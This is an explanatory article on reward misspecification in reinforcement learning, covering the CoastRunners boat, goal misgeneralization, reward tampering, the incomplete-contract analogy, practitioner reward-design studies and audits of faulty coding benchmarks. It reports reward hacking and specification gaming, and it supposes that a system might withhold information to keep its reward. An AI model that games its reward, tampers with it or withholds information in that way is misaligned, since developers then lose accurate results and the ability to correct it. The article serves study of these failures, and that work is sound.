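# Reward misspecification and the engineering limits that produce it

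## Specified rewards and what people want

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a warehouse or a conversation with a user. A program scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Reward misspecification occurs when the score differs so much from what people want that the highest-scoring behaviour is not the one they would prefer. Many of the best-known examples come from games and simulated robots, but the problem also affects language models, because developers now use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training these models.

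An agent's *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Training aims for a high total reward over a whole run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can earn different totals on different runs. A policy's *value* is its average total.

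### The boat race

The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The company was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

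The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to hit them again just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

Some invented numbers show why training led to circling. Suppose a run lasts at most ten minutes. Racing collects 1,000 points and ends the run after nine minutes, while circling collects 120 points a minute for all ten, or 1,200. A training procedure that compares totals will move the policy towards circling, and more training will not reverse this, because the total contains no term for finishing. If the targets did not reappear, circling would earn the points for its three targets only once, and racing would score best under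 the same reward function. Dharna and colleagues conclude from the case that one cannot judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment in which the agent will pursue it.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that helps an agent learn a task whose real success signal is rare. OpenAI describes the points as the game's own scoring system. Either way, they have the same effect on the best policy. Dharna and colleagues recount a similar case from a 2021 competition built on NetHack, a dungeon game that agents almost never win. Many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of progressing towards the end of the game.

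### Measuring the gap

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) traces the problem of aligning AI with human aims to a difference between the reward function that designers specify and what the relevant people value. The *specified reward*, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the one the system trains on. The *true reward* is the reward function that would rank outcomes as the relevant people do, if such a function exists. For the boat, the specified reward was points, and the true reward was something like a prize for finishing the race, with a larger prize for a better place.

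Engineers do not always write the specified reward by hand. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards for language models that come from human judgments, from the judgments of another AI model, and from automatic checks such as running a program against tests. Each of these can differ from what people want. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, the specified reward was human evaluators' approval of answers, while people wanted the answers to be correct. The feedback made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

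A natural measure of the gap is the true reward that people lose when the system does as well as possible on the specified one. Write V(π) for the value of a policy π by the true reward. Let π_true be the policy that scores best by the true reward and π_spec the policy that scores best by the specified reward. Then

loss = V(π_true) − V(π_spec).

Theorists call this quantity "regret". If the true reward for the boat is 1 for finishing and 0 for anything else, circling in the lagoon has a regret of 1.

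Many differences between two reward functions don't change which behavior scores highest. If every score in the invented race is multiplied by ten, circling still beats racing, by 12,000 to 10,000. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat two reward functions as equivalent when they put all the policies under consideration in the same order. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless if all runs last equally long, because every total shifts by the same amount. But if the agent can end a run early, the constant can change which behavior scores highest. In the invented race, subtracting 300 points a minute leaves racing on −1,700 and circling on −1,800, so racing wins.

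A reward that misstates the relative worth of things can still be harmless, depending on the options the agent has. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the clean rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the engineers specify a reward of 1 for each. A robot with time for the whole house cleans all three rooms, and nothing is lost. Suppose instead that it has time either for the attic and bedroom together or for the kitchen alone. It cleans the attic and bedroom, because the specified reward is 2 for those rooms and 1 for the kitchen. Their true worth is only 2.5, compared with 3 for the kitchen, so the loss is 0.5. If the kitchen were worth only 2, the robot's choice would be right.

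*Reward misspecification* is a difference between specified and true reward that changes which behaviour scores best. Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's order of preference. By that standard, the cleaning robot's reward would be misspecified even if the robot always had time for the whole house. A stricter standard is useful because training passes through a sequence of policies and often stops short of the best one. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask whether any change in policy that improves one reward could lower the other. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a mathematical analysis of one common family of training methods, proves that an error can also do damage when the best output keeps the highest score. A middling reward for a bad output can make the policy stall near that output, which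 slows the rise in true reward.

Loss in this sense also differs from harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing a system with the best possible policy cannot show whether it makes things worse or is only less useful than it could be. They propose a second comparison, with the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no deployment, though the result is hardly a catastrophe. The boat lost everything compared with the best policy but little compared with no deployment, since the race would not have been finished without the agent either.

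*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the specified reward but fails to serve the purpose people wrote it for. Krakovna and colleagues, who call it specification gaming, describe an agent whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. Misspecification is a relation between two reward functions, so it can exist without reward hacking. A weak learning algorithm may never find the loophole that a better one exploits.

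*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. An agent trained on the specified reward is hacking it if it earns less true reward than the base policy does. This definition is precise, but whether an agent counts as hacking depends on which base policy is chosen. Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent can do worse than a good base policy and still be useful.

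### Wrong goals and corrupted signals

An agent can also go wrong even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the right one during training.

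*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and received negative rewards, although it could observe them as they arrived.

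The specified reward that an agent earns while it misbehaves distinguishes goal misgeneralization from misspecification. The boat, whose reward was misspecified, scored above human players, while the agents in CoinRun and among the spheres, which had learned the wrong goal, scored badly. A better reward would have helped the boat, whereas CoinRun already had the right reward and needed more varied training. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

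The line between reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization is partly a matter of convention. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of a task's specification, so by their definition a set of levels in which the coin never moves is a poor specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur together, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it.

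*Reward tampering* is interference with the machinery that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes that machinery as a program that computes the reward, the data supplied to the program, and sometimes a way for users to correct it. An agent might alter the program, influence the corrections or falsify the data. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. The boat did not tamper with its reward, since it hit real targets and collected points that the rules allowed.

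Everitt and colleagues do not count merely gaming a reward function as tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, arguing that a reward function could in principle forbid it if the description of the situation includes the effects of the interference. The distinction is still useful to engineers, because a more accurate rule for scoring boat races does not protect the computer that keeps the score.

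### Whose wants count

"What people want" depends on which people are meant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include the designer, the user and anyone else the system's behaviour affects. The boat race involves only the designer's intention, but whether the boat failed still depends on the purpose of the exercise. A researcher testing whether an algorithm can maximize a given score would count the boat's behaviour in the lagoon as a success because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, such a researcher has no reason to mind a loophole.

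Another difficulty is that a system can change its users' preferences. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system rewarded for satisfying drivers. It could earn a high reward either by giving good directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. Even a reward that matches users' preferences exactly can fail to reflect the welfare of other people affected. For example, a short cut that pleases every driver may fill a quiet residential street with cars.

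Referring to *the* true reward ignores conflicts between people's interests. Marklund and colleagues explicitly assume that their true reward represents the preferences of one designer, who could in principle write them down given enough time. This assumption makes it possible to write V(π) and subtract one value from another, but it is much less secure when a single number has to represent many people with different interests.

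Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and attribute part of it to engineering limits on the rewards that designers can successfully deploy. This raises the questions of which engineering limits produce the gap between the specified and the true reward, and whether anything can close it.

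## Why designers leave things out

Some rewards go wrong because their designers left something out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that carries boxes across a room, an example they take from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. The robot learns its route in a room without obstacles, and its reward depends only on the boxes it moves. After deployment, a vase of water appears on the route. Going around the vase would earn the robot no extra reward, so it stays on its route and knocks the vase over.

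Suppose the owner hires a person instead and offers her the same terms, a fixed sum for each box with no mention of vases. She will walk round the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to *implied terms*, the obligations that law and custom add to what the parties wrote down. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or find it harder to get another. People may criticize her, and she may feel ashamed. These consequences make the short route less attractive to her, although her pay per box stays the same.

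She can also tell when the obligation lapses. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody will mind if she breaks the vase. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will slow their recovery, she may still have to go around it. A fixed penalty for broken vases would make the robot get some of these cases wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict what a community would condemn.

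### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists use the term *complete contingent contract* for an enforceable agreement that fixes what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the employer's aims, but people can almost never write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise is less complete than it looks, because the parties probably do not intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

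A reward function, like a contract, assigns payoffs to actions and situations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons contracts have gaps with reasons reward functions have them.

| Reason | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | The parties do not think of a circumstance, such as a hurricane | The designer does not think of a side effect, such as a broken vase |
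| Costly drafting or engineering | The parties decide that further terms are not worth the effort | The designer decides that further cases are not worth finding or coding |
| Non-contractibility or non-implementability | A court cannot observe or verify the circumstance | No known technique can train a system on the reward the designer wants |
| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The designer expects to change the reward when more information arrives |
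| Completion by a third party | A court fills the gap if a dispute arises | Someone fills the gap later, for example by further training |
| Strategic omission | One party keeps quiet to protect an advantage | The designer withholds information to improve learning |

Bounded rationality and the effort that engineering takes can lead designers to write exactly the same reward function. For example, one designer might not penalize breaking a vase because they never imagined one, while another might suspect that the room contains fragile things but decide not to list them. More time would help the second designer, but the first needs someone to point out the vase.

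Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield classify engineering limits as a form of non-implementability. A designer may know exactly what she wants to reward but have no way to measure it or train on it.

Designers may also leave gaps on purpose, even when a complete reward is feasible, because they expect to know more later. It then matters how much harm the system can do in the meantime. The parallel with contracts is loosest for completion by a third party, which LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, interpret as fine-tuning (further training on new data or tasks). A court is independent of the parties and tries to work out what they meant, but the company that fine-tunes a model has often written the original reward itself.

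The parallel for strategic omission also needs some adjustment, since designers do not bargain with their machines. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to image classifiers that developers train on one kind of data and use on another, such as computer-generated and real objects. Some of these classifiers work better on the new data if the developers hide from the network which kind it is processing. More speculatively, an advanced system that expects its designer to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep its current one.

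Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that an AI system differs from a hired person, who has interests of her own and needs a contract that gives her a reason to serve her employer's. The system starts with only the goal its designer sets. They argue that a conflict still arises once the system optimizes a reward that differs from what people want.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which turns the idea into a mathematical problem, describes the original comparison as mostly a conceptual framework. The comparison classifies causes but does not estimate how common each one is.

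*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison with incomplete contracts to language models. A developer might reward a model for avoiding "harmful bias", but what counts as harmful or as bias depends on the context. The paper also presents the objection that this approach treats alignment as a problem of what the designer knows, when it is first of all a political question of who decides what the model should optimize for. The objection has force where people disagree about the vase, but it does not explain why a designer whose wishes nobody disputes still fails to write them down.

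### When it pays to stop

Leaving things out can be a sensible decision. A *contingency* is a circumstance that affects how good an outcome is. Suppose a designer can list the contingencies in order of importance, and that omitting contingency i from the reward costs 1000/2ⁱ in expectation: 500 for the first, 250 for the second, and so on. Writing any one of them into the reward costs 10 in engineering time. The sixth is worth writing, because omitting it would cost 15.6. Omitting the seventh would cost only 7.8. A rational designer therefore stops after six and accepts an expected loss of

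1000/2⁷ + 1000/2⁸ + 1000/2⁹ + … = 1000/2⁶ ≈ 15.6.

With the 60 spent on writing, the total comes to 75.6. Covering the seventh contingency as well would raise it to 77.8.

The designer calculates the expected damage from each contingency by multiplying its probability by the damage it would do. The mistake is taking those probabilities from ordinary behaviour. Suppose every contingency does damage of 1,000 when it occurs, and contingency i occurs in one run out of 2ⁱ. The tenth then occurs about once in a thousand runs and does damage of about 1 per run on average, so omitting it looks harmless. But if the system can gain reward by bringing that contingency about, training will make it more frequent. If the system brings it about on every run, the expected damage rises from 1 to 1,000, which the designer could have avoided by spending 10. In CoastRunners, for example, the boat circled endlessly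 in a lagoon, which someone who had watched only people play the game would have thought too rare to be worth a rule.

Optimization does not make every omission dangerous. A vase in a far corner of the room is safe, because hitting it would not help the robot deliver boxes. The designer therefore needs to know how much reward the system could gain from each omitted contingency, as well as how often it normally occurs. The gain is much harder to estimate than the frequency, because it depends on behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

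LaCroix and Bengio give a mathematical reason to expect problems at the limits set by written rules. When a system maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and a maximum exists, at least one best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. A delivery robot that gets more reward for going faster will travel at exactly the speed limit, so if the designer sets the limit slightly too high, the robot will be too fast by the full amount of the error. They note that more general problems can have solutions away from the boundary. They also argue that the number of explicit rules needed may grow exponentially as a system gains more possible actions. They support this with a theorem about how many linear pieces a neural network's function can contain, which is suggestive but does not establish how many rules a reward needs.

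*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes a more specific argument about cost. It considers an AI agent that uses several software tools. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since the agent may pass one tool's output wrongly to the other. If all pairs interact, T tools create at least T + T(T − 1)/2 things to check, which is 55 for ten tools and 5,050 for a hundred. If the developers can run only five checks per tool, they can cover at most 50 of the 55 (91 percent) with ten tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 (10 percent) with a hundred.

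Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They also prove, within their model, that an optimized agent puts too little effort into whatever the developers leave unchecked. The coverage result assumes that each thing to check needs a separate investment, which may be too pessimistic because one test of the finished work can sometimes catch mistakes in many pairs of tools.

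### What practitioners write

The stopping calculation assumes that the designer knows what her reward will lead to. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether practitioners know this, using a task simple enough that they did not have to leave anything out. The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty.

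Participants had to choose four reward values, one each for when the agent was hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, expresses the task exactly, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it.

The 30 participants were mostly graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning, from four American research universities. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the researchers promised a bonus for the ten best agents. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners, which means 53 percent of the participants had failed to express the task.

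The researchers asked participants to think aloud and found that most (83 percent) made the mistake of judging how good each situation was by itself. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. This participant set the rewards at 1 for neither, −1 for both, 0.3 for only hungry and −0.35 for only thirsty.

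The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink, even though the ranking sounds plausible. By a rough calculation, if the food is nine steps away, the agent gains 2.7 points on the walk there and about 10 while eating, until thirst returns. It then loses 9 on the walk back. The whole trip earns less than 4 points in 28 steps, which is less than the agent would earn by drinking for that long. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards add up over a run.

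The four numbers covered every combination of hunger and thirst, so these participants had not forgotten a circumstance. They misjudged what an agent would do with the numbers, and a longer list of contingencies would not have corrected that mistake. Bounded rationality therefore includes misjudging an agent's behavior as well as failing to think of things like vases.

Practitioners usually look for such mistakes by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and train again. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way. The method can fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their submission with some standard algorithm. One of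 them rejected a reward that scored 138,092 over all of training and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

In a larger computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed the real task after training on them. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. All this evidence comes from one small game. People with more than an hour would presumably catch some of their errors, but most practical tasks also require them to choose more than four numbers.

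Researchers who had much more time also made serious mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten closely, mostly by corresponding with their authors. It compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Scores could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

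In an invented example, a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a crash. Crashing after 500 metres scores 400, while staying parked scores 0. Raising the penalty to 600 makes that crash score −100, which is worse than staying parked. But a full trip of 1,000 metres still scores 1,000, so a car that completes one trip in ten and crashes halfway on the other nine averages 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 10 points per trip, which is still more than it would score by staying parked.

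Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which each of nine published rewards would make driving and staying parked equally good. Even under the most cautious reward, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These rewards were for research, and one was for a racing video game.

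The designers also had a reason to keep the penalty low. An agent that drives badly early in training may respond to a heavy penalty by learning never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the agent improves its driving.

The review found several other kinds of gap. A reward for progress that leaves out passengers' comfort does not penalize violent acceleration. At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, often to encourage habits that usually go with good driving. One reward penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from someone behaving unpredictably at the roadside. All eight groups of authors who described their design process had used trial and error. This may have helped, since Knox and colleagues found no loopholes as blatant as the boat's and suspect that the designers had noticed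 and removed them. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still concluded that driving research paid too little attention to reward design.

Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. They write a reward as computer code, start the training, study the results and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots. Of 67 policies for walking and crawling, nine earned at least 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the behaviour, and both had helped write the paper, but the force measurement does not depend on their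 judgement. According to the paper, task descriptions usually state what to achieve and leave much of how to achieve it unstated.

Automation reduces the effort of writing a contingency into a reward. If that effort falls from 10 to 1 in the stopping calculation, the designer covers nine contingencies instead of six, and the expected loss drops from 15.6 to about 2. But somebody still has to notice that the force on the patient's arm matters, and the remaining loss is still an estimate based on ordinary behaviour.

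### A wrong picture of the machine

A designer may also cover everything she considers relevant but be mistaken about how the machine works. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine an agent that can press one of two switches. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and then the run ends. The designer wants the safe state but mistakenly believes the left switch leads to it, so she gives pressing that switch the higher reward. This reward would be correct if the machine worked as she believes, but it leads the agent to the unsafe state.

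Mechergui and Sreedharan describe what a designer wants as a set of expectations about how often the agent will visit certain states, such as "never" or "at least sometimes". A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy she thinks it could produce would meet her expectations on the machine as she understands it. They call such a reward misspecified if at least one of the best policies on the real machine breaks an expectation. The reward for the left switch is both human-sufficient and misspecified.

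They then use the switches to prove that sometimes no single reward meets the designer's expectations both in her picture and on the real machine. A reward in this example assigns a number to each switch. The left switch must have the higher number in her picture, but the right switch must have it on the real machine. Any reward that worked in practice would therefore look wrong to her. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense here to speak of one true reward, although her expectation of reaching the safe state applies equally well to the picture and the machine.

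The proof depends on what the reward can refer to. If the designer could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would be right in both cases, because the machine would press whichever switch led there. This would follow the textbook advice, repeated by Knox and colleagues, to specify how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them. But the machine would have to be able to recognize the safe state.

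Designers also leave some things out because they are wrong about what the machine can do. A designer who thinks that a robot cannot jump onto a table has no reason to include a penalty for doing so. The omission matters only if she is wrong, because the robot can then jump onto the table without being penalized.

Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a method that works backwards from the specified reward. A program uses the designer's beliefs about how the machine works to find the states that no optimal policy would visit, which she may want to avoid, and the states that every optimal policy would visit, which may be her goals. It then looks for a policy that avoids all the possible dangers and reaches all the possible goals on the real machine. If it cannot find one, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict.

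In tests on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, the program needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, and its design guarantees that any policy it settles on meets the designer's expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. That version asked no questions, and its policies broke between about one and six expectations on average. The researchers gave their program a complete account of the designer's mistaken beliefs about the machine, which real systems would not have. A developer with that information could often correct the mistakes directly.

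## What can be measured and learned from

Even when a designer knows exactly what she wants, the training program can compute the reward only from what it can record, and the agent has to earn that reward often enough to learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these engineering limits with the cost of enforcing a contract, which leads people to omit terms when a breach would be expensive to prove.

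Sometimes a reward leaves out something important because no sensor measures it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models to draft rewards for tasks such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. The models discuss what people might care about, work out which of those things the available observations can measure, and turn the measurable ones into code. The reward can then include the share of the population in critical condition, but it would omit loneliness, which may also matter a great deal, unless some observation recorded it.

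### Measured and unmeasured work

An agent may take time away from whatever its reward leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this effect in human workers, starting from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

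Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a contractor who renovates a house to show when the opponents are right. The contractor spends t₁ hours on care and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot measure, and t₂ hours on finishing quickly, which she can. The homeowner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured progress. The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the contractor's burden depends only on the total t₁ + t₂, so an hour of either kind of work is equally tiring. The second is that a job done with no care is worth nothing to the homeowner.

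If α is even slightly above zero, the contractor gains by moving an hour from care to speed, because the move takes no extra effort and earns a bonus. The same holds for every remaining hour of care, so t₁ falls to zero and the job is worthless. With no bonus, the contractor has no reason to favour speed and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even though speed is easy to measure and the contractor would respond to a bonus.

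Suppose the job is worth t₁ × t₂ and the contractor will work eight hours without any bonus. Splitting those hours evenly makes the job worth 4 × 4 = 16. A bonus might persuade the contractor to work ten hours, but all ten would go into speed, so the job would be worth 0 × 10 = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only beyond it, so a contractor on a fixed wage will still work in their model. They cite evidence from fast-food chains that fits the theory. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant someone else owns.

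The contractor's problem also arises with AI systems. Effort doesn't burden them as it does a contractor, but their resources are limited. A robot may have 200 steps to complete a task, and a coding agent may have an hour. Any time the coding agent spends making its code readable is time it can't spend on passing tests. If its reward depends only on the tests, and more time on them always raises the expected reward, even slightly, the best policy is to spend the whole hour on them.

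A worker on a fixed wage can still follow instructions, but a reward that is the same whatever the agent does gives the training procedure no basis for favouring one behaviour over another. Making the only reward smaller does not help either, because rescaling it does not change the best policy. A weaker incentive matters only relative to something else, such as a second reward or a penalty for departing from the system's starting behaviour.

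Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield have such a comparison in mind when they apply the result to self-driving cars. A designer can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is much harder. They suggest that the designer may have to reward quick arrival less than she could, so that an unreliable reward for cooperation still has an effect.

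Suppose letting another driver merge delays the car by five seconds. The designer gives 1 point for each second saved and 10 points for each courtesy the car's software detects, but the software detects only three courtesies in ten. Letting someone in then earns 3 points on average and loses 5, so the car never does it. If the designer halves the reward for speed, the loss falls to 2.5 points and the car starts to let people in. Doubling the reward for courtesy would have the same effect, because only the ratio between the two rewards matters. But either change also increases the net reward for triggering the software without helping anyone, for instance by slowing down beside an empty lane.

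Some tasks support each other instead of competing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the school should reward test scores more strongly. Similarly, an agent on a long software project may need readable code to pass later tests, in which case the tests indirectly reward readability.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Some AI tasks can be divided this way, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that others may not be. A robot that fetches coffee must also avoid harming people in the break room, and its designer cannot leave that duty to a second robot.

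### Tests that make mistakes

Even when a program can check for success, the check may be wrong. Developers commonly train coding models by running each program the model writes against a set of tests and giving a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. The tests might, for example, reject 5 percent of correct programs and accept 5 percent of incorrect ones.

| Out of 1,000 attempts | If 20 percent are correct | If 2 percent are correct |
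|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that earn the reward | 190 of 200 | 19 of 20 |
| Incorrect programs that earn the reward | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
| Share of rewards that go to incorrect programs | 17 percent | 72 percent |

The tests are equally accurate in both columns, but incorrect programs receive most of the rewards in the second because there are so many more of them. Harder tasks therefore need stricter tests. To bring incorrect programs' share of the rewards back down to 17 percent, the tests would have to accept only about 0.4 percent of them instead of 5 percent.

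Surprisingly, training can still work when most rewards go to incorrect programs. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO, a widely used method in which a model attempts the same task several times. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes attempts with high results more likely and attempts with low results less likely. On average, the result for a correct attempt exceeds the result for an incorrect one by

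J/σ, where J = (share of correct programs accepted) − (share of incorrect programs accepted).

In the example, J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 in both columns. A correct program is 19 times as likely as an incorrect one to earn the reward, so training makes correct programs more common. The errors mainly slow training down. When 2 percent of attempts are correct, σ is about 0.25, compared with 0.14 for perfect tests, and by this formula learning is about half as fast as with perfect tests. When 20 percent are correct, it is about 86 percent as fast.

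Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model on Python tasks with corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

This result depends on the errors being random, but real tests tend to miss particular mistakes. If one kind of incorrect program passes every time, it gets a reward of 1 on every attempt, while a correct program averages 0.95. Training will then favour the incorrect program, even though the tests reject 95 percent of incorrect programs overall.

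### Audits of real tests

Audits of coding tasks have found error rates far above the 5 percent in the example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark that developers had used since 2024 to compare coding models. In each task, the model has to fix a reported problem from a real software project without seeing the tests, which come from the project's own code change. Software engineers had already reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound.

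In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that the task description did not mention. A further 5.1 percent had other flaws.

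One task was to make a diagram tool use Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution with a different function name failed. Another task came from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the roughly 82 faulty tasks still make up 16 percent of the 500. Some models could pass faulty tests by remembering the original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

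OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do.

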